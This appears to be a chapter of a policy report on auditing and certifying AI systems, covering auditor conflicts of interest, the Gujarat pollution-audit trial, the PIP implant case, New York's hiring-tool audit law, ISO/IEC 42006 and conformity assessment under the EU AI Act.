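Process requirements are easier to audit because the auditor can read records, interview staff, and use much the same method for a hiring system as for a medical one. According to the Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, these requirements rest on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI systems. The institute adds that many AI applications can't operate without such processes, which is another reason to check them.

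The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, including of the algorithms that recommend content. According to Brown, most of the requirements concerned procedures, which the big accounting firms could handle, but the firms were much less prepared to assess how the algorithms behaved. There were hardly any agreed criteria for this, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown's firm would benefit from more demand for technical audits, but Kuch and Kirmes also acknowledge that AI lacks agreed thresholds.

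A performance requirement gives an auditor more evidence about outcomes, but only about the ones it measures. A system that ranked CVs at random would, on average, shortlist equal shares of men and women, so it would pass the fairness test despite being useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore recommends that employers demand evidence that a tool is both fair and competent at judging candidates.

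The best requirements often combine a process with a threshold. A rule such as "Test every release for bias, and do not release it if the ratio is below 0.8" would have stopped the manager at the Seoul company who signed the form and approved a biased release. The auditor could check the records and repeat some of the tests. A process requirement alone is still useful where nobody can yet set a sensible threshold, because it produces measurements that could help someone set one later.

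### Self-certifying an emotion-recognition system

The emotion-recognition experiment by Autischer and colleagues shows how much an assessment depends on the choice of measure. Under Fraunhofer's catalogue, assessors collect data and documents and use them to argue that a system meets each criterion. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only fairness and reliability, for which their targets included a minimum accuracy of 60 per cent.

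The original model sorted faces into four emotions and was right about 54 per cent of the time, much better than guessing. Technical tests showed that its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39. Its confidence scores were therefore almost useless for identifying doubtful cases. This also matters for oversight, because the EDPS suggests showing such scores to the people who check a system's decisions.

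The researchers rebuilt the model and added training data. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent and average confidence to 79 per cent, and they concluded that the system met the requirements for both topics. But if the 79 per cent covers all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about 11 points. A stricter criterion would have required average confidence to match accuracy.

The fairness results also depended on judgement. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for white faces and about 62 per cent for Black faces, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was only 46 per cent, far below the overall minimum for the system. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more training data and older people were not the main audience for the film installation. They noted that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses.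 That is reasonable for an artwork, but a buyer who saw only the overall result would not know that the system performed so poorly for older people.

The assessment did not cover the other four topics, including whether people could control the system. It also did not consider whether anyone should use it. Since February 2025, EU law has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that installed the system to watch its staff would break this law, however accurate the system was.

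### Can a technical standard settle questions of rights?

Critics of certification object that a technical standard cannot settle questions of fundamental rights. One reason is that rights belong to individuals, while thresholds usually apply to groups. Suppose a standard requires the selection rate for women to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men. A system that shortlists 240 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women would pass. If the 440 places had been split equally, twenty more women would have been shortlisted, and passing the threshold does not settle whether those women's rights were violated.

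Courts also have to weigh circumstances that nobody can list in advance. For example, a fitness test for firefighters may exclude more women than men, and a court may have to decide whether the job requires it. It also matters who has the authority to decide. A working group convened partly by the University of Toronto argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that the standards system is the wrong place to decide what responsible AI means, and that governments should set the objectives first. The group concedes that governments have too few experts who understand both AI and certification.

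Defenders of standards can reply that a standard can specify how to calculate the ratio, which records to keep and how to plant errors, and leave courts and regulators to judge what is lawful. This approach would suit the UK's rules on automated decisions. The ICO asks whether a person had real influence over the decision, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. This can't be reduced to a formula, but a good log could help a rejected applicant prove that the recruiter had opened her CV for only four seconds.

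The European standards bodies' draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers an area where the case for separating evidence from judgement is convincing. A companion draft, which Germany's standards body lists as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight, where that separation will be harder.

The reply is weaker when a standard sets thresholds, because a busy regulator may treat a pass as proof that the company has respected people's rights. Methods matter too, because age discrimination will be harder to prove if a standard requires companies to compare men with women but not older applicants with younger ones. Legislators can limit the damage by stating that a certificate is evidence and not a defence. They also have to decide whether to allow a use at all, as the EU did with emotion recognition at work. The Dutch authority warns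 that organisations can focus so much on the details of human review that they fail to notice the decision itself is unethical.

### Publication, complaints, withdrawal and liability

Even a well-designed audit leaves out the applicant, who neither bought the system nor commissioned the audit. For the applicant to hold anyone to account, the company would have to publish the audit's scope, the version tested, the methods, the results for each group and any uncorrected faults. Employers would also have to tell applicants that they use such a system, because people can't challenge an automated decision they don't know about. The ICO found that employers need to inform applicants better.

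Applicants then need a way to complain. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a data protection law, requires employers to let candidates contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Complaints can also alert auditors to errors that don't appear in the logs. But a woman can't tell from her own rejection that the system ranks women lower, so a regulator or trade union may need figures for all applicants.

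A certification body can withdraw a certificate only if it learns of a problem, so it matters who has to report one. The *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline 2026* (2026), published by Know Center, where two of the emotion-recognition researchers work, requires companies seeking certification to monitor themselves at set intervals and confirm to the certifier that they are doing so. But a company that finds a serious fault has a reason to keep quiet. The certifier would be better protected if buyers and job applicants could report faults to it directly. Withdrawing a certificate does nothing for people an employer has already rejected unless the employer must also review those decisions.

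Finally, somebody has to pay for the harm. The Dutch authority warns against leaving responsibility with the reviewer alone, although the recruiter who clicked "reject" is the easiest person to blame. Gaube and colleagues point out that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. It makes more sense to hold the employer liable and let it recover money from the Seoul company if the software was at fault. If the certification body also had to pay when it missed something a competent auditor would have found, it would have a good reason to look harder, but it would probably also charge more and certify fewer systems.

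## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Liability gives a certification body a reason to look hard for faults, but its customers may prefer a body that doesn't. Suppose two bodies offer to audit the maker of the CV-screening system. One plans eight days of work and often finds major nonconformities. The other plans five, charges less and has never refused a certificate. Buyers will see much the same certificate either way, so the Seoul company has good reason to pick the cheaper body, even if its managers are honest and nobody takes a bribe. The stricter body loses business until it becomes more lenient or closes.

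There are several remedies for this conflict of interest, and each has a weakness.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator's computer picks the auditor | Somebody needs the authority to impose the choice |
| Common fund | Auditors receive a fixed fee from a fund, not from the client | An auditor can take the fee and do little work |
| Repeat checks | A second assessor redoes a sample of the work without warning | The two assessors may start to collude |
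| Rotation | The company must change auditors every few years | It can pick another lenient one |
| Ban on consultancy | The auditor can't sell advice to companies it audits | The audit fee still depends on pleasing the client |
| Liability | The auditor compensates people harmed by its negligence | Court cases can take many years |
| Public reporting | Outsiders can read the results and compare auditors | Companies may publish only good results |

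### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to be audited yearly. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution board. As safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports.

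Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

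The researchers ran a two-year trial with the pollution board, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

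Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings there as within the legal limits, but only 56 per cent of the repeat measurements were, so about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings were false passes. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements.

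The new system reduced false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of this was a fall in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, reports a 28 per cent reduction in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was.

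The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The pollution board rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but no randomised comparison confirms it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody rechecked them, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

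Gujarat has adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by an organisation that supported the trial, reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecks in 2012 but did not get a court's consent until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice. As of 2019, however, the board had not begun the on-site rechecks. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but kept rules under which plants certify their own compliance.

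### What carries over to AI

AI audits have the same conflict of interest as pollution audits. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Their results also cast doubt on whether rotating auditors is enough, since Gujarat's auditors reported falsely despite the three-year limit. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and some of the remedies are easier to apply to AI than to pollution, while others are harder.

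Repeat checks could work well for tests of a finished system, because a stored copy stays the same, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. A second laboratory can run the same 5,000 pairs of CVs through a stored copy of the Seoul company's system and compare the results with the first laboratory's. If the second laboratory writes its own CVs, however, the two may disagree even if both are honest, because there is no agreed way to measure bias. A regulator would then have little basis for cutting an auditor's pay for inaccuracy.

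An audit of a management system is also harder to repeat. An engineer who has already explained the bias tests to one auditor will give a more polished account to another ten days later. The second auditor can still pull a fresh sample of records and check whether the first auditor missed obvious gaps.

Random assignment would be hardest for frontier models. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than the number of organisations that can assess a frontier developer in depth. It also takes time to learn how a developer works. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic for a single assessment, and much of what they learned would be lost if a different team came every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this. A regulator could, for example, assign an evaluator for three years and have another repeat part of its work.

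A developer can influence evaluators without paying them, because it decides what they see and sometimes whether they can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review, although it didn't use it. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not remove this influence unless they also had guaranteed access and the right to publish unfavourable findings.

Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that could assign auditors and punish polluters. Most AI certificates are voluntary, so nobody has the authority to assign an auditor to the Seoul company. Even an honest report might change little if no regulator or buyer acted on it.

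### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had certified that the implants met European safety rules. It acted as a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state designates to carry out third-party assessments required by EU law. PIP had appointed TÜV to audit its quality system.

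TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed about the routine duties. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But given evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.

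Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany and brought the case, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read delivery notes and invoices. A French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reached a similar conclusion in 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges said TÜV should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier obviously did not match the number of implants it made.

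An AI auditor could make the same kind of comparison, using outside records that are harder for a company to falsify. Suppose the Seoul company's certificate covers a system built on one general-purpose model, but the company secretly uses a cheaper model for most CVs. Its documents for the auditor might look perfect, but its bills from the first model's developer would be too low for the number of CVs it had processed.

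PIP was insolvent, so women sued TÜV for compensation. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix cleared it in 2015, leaving hundreds of women to pay back the damages they had received. In 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal court's decision. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the Cour de cassation, like the EU's court, required a notified body to take specific measures when evidence suggested that the manufacturer might not be complying.

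In 2021, in a separate appeal, the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a ruling that covered more than 13,000 women. The Cour de cassation partly overturned this judgment in May 2023 (*Arrêt n° 299 FS-B*). According to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the case then went to the appeal court in Lyon, and other rulings that year finally barred some of the plaintiffs from claiming. In 2024, however, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), this was because TÜV should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances, that could have revealed the defect.

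German courts, by contrast, had found TÜV not liable in every PIP case they decided before the question went to the EU's court, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The EU's court ruled that notified bodies exist to protect the final users of medical devices, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Women harmed by the same certified product therefore had different chances of compensation in different countries.

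PIP also deceived TÜV. A French criminal case ended with the courts recognising TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. Being deceived doesn't excuse TÜV from checking PIP's gel purchases, because a company that wants to cheat will try to deceive its auditor too. But the threat of liability is a weak incentive if courts are still arguing about an auditor's duties fourteen years after the product left the market.

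### New York City's bias audits

New York City relies mainly on public reporting. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the employer or in the outcome.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers in the first months after the law took effect and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have notified applicants by email, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool.

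Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether they need an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. One employer might give the Seoul company's ranking 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent, while another does the reverse. Only the second employer would need an audit, though both use the same system. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer needed one.

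The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. The law has no pass mark, but nearly all the audits reported ratios between groups above 0.8, a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had good reason to withhold them, because they could help applicants sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for breaking the audit law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

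Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the training data or the software's internal workings. The city can regulate employers in New York but not foreign developers.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law largely by responding to complaints, and job applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's Comptroller, published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17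 possible breaches, while the department had found one.

The Comptroller had in effect rechecked the regulator's work, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's auditors. According to a newsletter from DiNapoli's office, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or publish audits. Public reporting is also least able to reach those employers.

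The department has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement, and in April RiskTemplate described the shift to proactive enforcement as still under way. Inspections could uncover tools that employers have not disclosed, but an employer could still avoid the audit by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

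### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certification bodies

The bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 have had more detailed rules to follow since July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds to the general requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It noted that many of the hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance also develop AI. BSI has a commercial interest, since it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

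ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) is strictest about consultancy. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, it can tell the Seoul company that its records of bias tests need improvement, but it can't recommend a particular solution. Its staff may teach public courses if they provide only generic, publicly available information.

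Under the general standard, an auditor who has advised a company on its management system should normally wait at least two years before auditing it. The same period applies if the advice came from another firm with ties to the certification body.

Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must understand the technology it is auditing and all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Those who review the audit and decide on the certificate need similar knowledge. Another binding annex covers how to calculate audit time, which should make it harder for certification bodies to compete by cutting audits short, as Gujarat's auditors did.

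Certification bodies must also have insurance or equivalent cover, in an amount that reflects their clients' turnover. It covers losses connected with a client's failure to follow ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO specifies that it is not product liability cover. An applicant wrongly rejected by a faulty system would still need a law that gave her a claim against the certifier.

Accreditation bodies can use the standard as a checklist when they assess certification bodies. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has made such a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The certification body names the document that addresses each clause, and NABCB's assessors then mark the clause as met or not met and add comments.

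Such a review can show that a certification body has a rule against consultancy, but not whether its staff obey it. To check this, assessors would have to examine contracts and watch auditors at work. They could learn even more by sending a second team, unannounced, to repeat part of an audit. The most severe penalty is to refuse or withdraw accreditation, which does a certification body serious harm if its customers need accredited certificates, but very little if they don't.

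Under both standards, the client still chooses its certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to examine its sources of income, demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, and consult people with different interests about possible conflicts. But a body can easily demonstrate impartiality on paper, and Gujarat's auditors had worked under similar safeguards for years.

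### Desai's criticism of the White House accord

Assessors of frontier developers may have no such rules to follow. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to let outside assessors check their safeguards. In *Schellman CEO*, a November article for *Fortune*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements for assessors would probably bring it business.

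The objection is still sound. Under the accord as Desai describes it, one developer could give a team of experts broad access and let them publish criticism. Another could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Both could say they had undergone an independent assessment.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessor's work. Reports should explain what the assessor examined and what it left out. Desai also says that smaller developers must be able to afford the assessments, and accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. An accreditation scheme that tested only for experience in auditing procedures could exclude the people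 best able to find out what a model can do.

Disclosure would help readers discount a report from a firm with close ties to the developer. It would do less about leniency from firms that hope for future work, because they may have no relationship to disclose yet. A developer could meet all these requirements and still choose the qualified firm that had been most lenient with its competitors.

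## How the EU AI Act uses standards and conformity assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that sells a stand-alone high-risk system usually checks it itself. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, so no company has yet had to complete the procedure.

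### From classification to the CE mark

The Seoul company, the provider under the Act, first has to classify its CV-screening system. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, marking exams or recruitment. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

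An Annex III system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system. The Seoul company can't use this exception because its system profiles people by evaluating them individually, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

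The company then has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, record-keeping and dealing with regulators. The wording is broad. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and Article 10 requires providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, are meant to supply the detail.

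Checking an AI system for bias between men and women is legally simple, but checking for bias between ethnic groups requires data that European law normally restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data is not enough, and they must delete it afterwards. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to extend this permission to employers and others who use the systems.

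The company records its design choices, data, test results and oversight measures in a technical file. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The company's own staff then assess the system, a procedure the Act calls internal control. They confirm that the quality management system satisfies Article 17, examine the file to see whether the AI system meets the other requirements, and check that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file.

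If the system meets the requirements, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. Because the company is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative there. The employer in Munich can tell from the mark whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because that body's identification number would follow the letters "CE". The CV-screening system will have no number, because it didn't need an outside assessment.

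National regulators can later demand the technical file and order a faulty system off the market, and bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documents through the regulators. This gives the company a reason to keep the file accurate, but only if it thinks someone may ask for it. The company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which could well include replacing the underlying general-purpose model.

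### Which systems need a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| Kind of system | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | CV screening, exam marking, credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | Face recognition, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
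| Biometric systems that do not | The same | A notified body |
| AI in products under most of the product laws the Act lists | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | A braking system that uses AI | Product law decides, outside Article 43 |

If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can write common specifications itself. These affect the choice of conformity assessment route in the same way as harmonised standards.

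Legislators explained in recital 125 why they let providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Professional certifiers had mostly worked on product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. Legislators therefore limited compulsory outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and the Commission can extend it to CV screening later if notified bodies have the capacity. The reasoning is defensible, since few certifiers know how to measure discrimination in hiring. But without an agreed threshold for bias, a provider's own assessment is also hard to trust, and the provider has much more to gain from a favourable result than an outside certifier does.

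Even biometric systems may need a notified body only temporarily. A provider of face-recognition software needs one until the missing standards are in place, and can then assess its own software if it follows them in full. The same rule applies to the emotion-recognition system from the film installation, so a company that wanted to sell such a system in early 2028 would need a notified body if there were still no standards.

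For regulated products, the Act relies on procedures that legislators designed for products such as toys and lifts. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) compared these procedures with the one the AI Act lays down for notified bodies and found large differences. They work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but wrote in a personal capacity. Under some product laws, for example, a notified body examines a specimen, and the manufacturer then declares that the other units match it. Nobody has to audit the manufacturer's quality management system or check later whether it still works.

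Jacobs and colleagues argue that such an examination is inconclusive for AI because, for example, a system that keeps learning can get worse or more biased after the inspection. An assessor therefore has to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and keep the organisation under surveillance. The original Act required only the examination of the system. It added checks of the technical file, with tests if necessary, to the product procedures, but did not add an audit of the quality management system.

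The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus had the opposite fault. It added the audit of the quality management system but dropped the checks of the technical file, so under product laws that rely purely on quality assurance, a notified body could have approved an AI system without examining it. The final text appears to require both. Under the new Article 43(3), the assessment covers the quality management system and its later surveillance as well as the technical file, and the notified body can ask for more tests or run its own. The journal accepted the article in March, before the final text existed, and the article's main criticism no longer applies to the law as adopted.

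Two of the article's other criticisms still apply. The first concerns custom-made medical devices. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and European law exempts most custom-made devices from this, even dangerous ones. Custom-made software that helps doctors choose a treatment can therefore be in the highest risk class for medical devices, because a mistake may kill the patient, and still be exempt from all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design.

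The other criticism is that, under internal control, the Seoul company has to check its quality management system once, but no outsider checks each year whether staff follow it. The Act does require the company to monitor its product after sale, but voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would bring more regular outside scrutiny than the law does.

Some manufacturers can also avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, if their product law permits it. Under the original Act, one could argue that the law therefore did not "require" outside assessment and that the AI in the product was not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues rejected this reading because it would make part of Article 43 pointless. The European Union has since confirmed that manufacturers keep their choice of procedure even when the product contains high-risk AI. To avoid outside assessment, however, they must follow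 standards that cover all the AI requirements as well as those in the product law.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group covered by Article 43, so machinery manufacturers no longer face two sets of rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. That law already requires third-party assessment for safety functions that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

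### How EN 18286 acquired legal effect

A European standard has no special status in EU law until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, the Commission has cited only one, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in June 2021, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026.

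Adoption did not give EN 18286 legal effect. The Commission reviews a standard and, if satisfied, issues a decision to publish its reference, as it told the European Ombudsman during an investigation into how the AI standards were being drafted. It did this for EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October. A company that followed the standard in August had sensible procedures but no legal advantage from them.

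Since October, a provider that follows EN 18286 has benefited from a presumption of conformity. If the Seoul company meets the standard, a regulator must presume that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article, though the regulator can still prove otherwise. The company may instead satisfy Article 17 in its own way, but then it has to persuade the regulator without the presumption. A certificate to the rival international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does not provide the presumption, which gives EN 18286 an advantage in Europe.

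EN 18286 deals with how a provider organises its work, and its main link to the Act is Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect by announcing that it "changes everything". Following the standard does not oblige anyone to presume that the Seoul company's data meets Article 10 or that its rankings are fair. A buyer might still assume that it settles risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, because its procedures also touch on those matters.

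EN 18286 also does not exempt the seller of face-recognition software from needing a notified body. To be exempt, it must follow standards on the requirements for the system itself, and the Commission has not cited any. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that all the remaining standards, including those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still under development.

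### Why the EU postponed the rules

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. The first citation came a year later, eighteen months after the original deadline.

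Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, when no standard had legal effect. The Omnibus postponed these rules shortly before that date.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems under Annex III, including CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators' two main reasons were that standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Companies could have complied without standards, but each would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and regulators in different countries might have disagreed with its answer.

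Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo also believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The Omnibus changed more than dates, as the new Article 43(3) shows, but Raposo has a point about the delay. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

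The timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took 94 days to get from adoption to legal effect. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by 30 August 2027 for them to have legal effect by 2 December, and companies would still need time to put them into practice. The Omnibus also instructs the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the laws covering their products together.

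The delay can exempt companies from the new requirements for much longer than sixteen months. If the Seoul company lawfully sells its system in Europe before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives it a reason to launch early and then put off major changes, even ones that would make the rankings fairer. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

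### The shortage of notified bodies

Under the AI Act, a laboratory that has shown it is competent still needs a member state to make it a notified body. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the member state must verify and designate the body, then notify the Commission and the other member states. In March 2026 the testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric AI systems under the Act. It also needed designation before it could carry out assessments as a notified body.

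It is unclear how many bodies have completed both steps. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and what each may assess, so a provider should check that list rather than rely on press releases.

Counting the bodies would overstate the capacity for assessment, because each is designated only for particular kinds of system. The Omnibus introduced a set of codes to specify these kinds. Some codes cover uses, such as remote biometric identification or emotion recognition, and others cover technologies, such as systems that process images, audio or text. A body with the codes for identifying people from images could not use them to assess a system that detects emotions in voices. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents, which few assessors can have much experience of testing.

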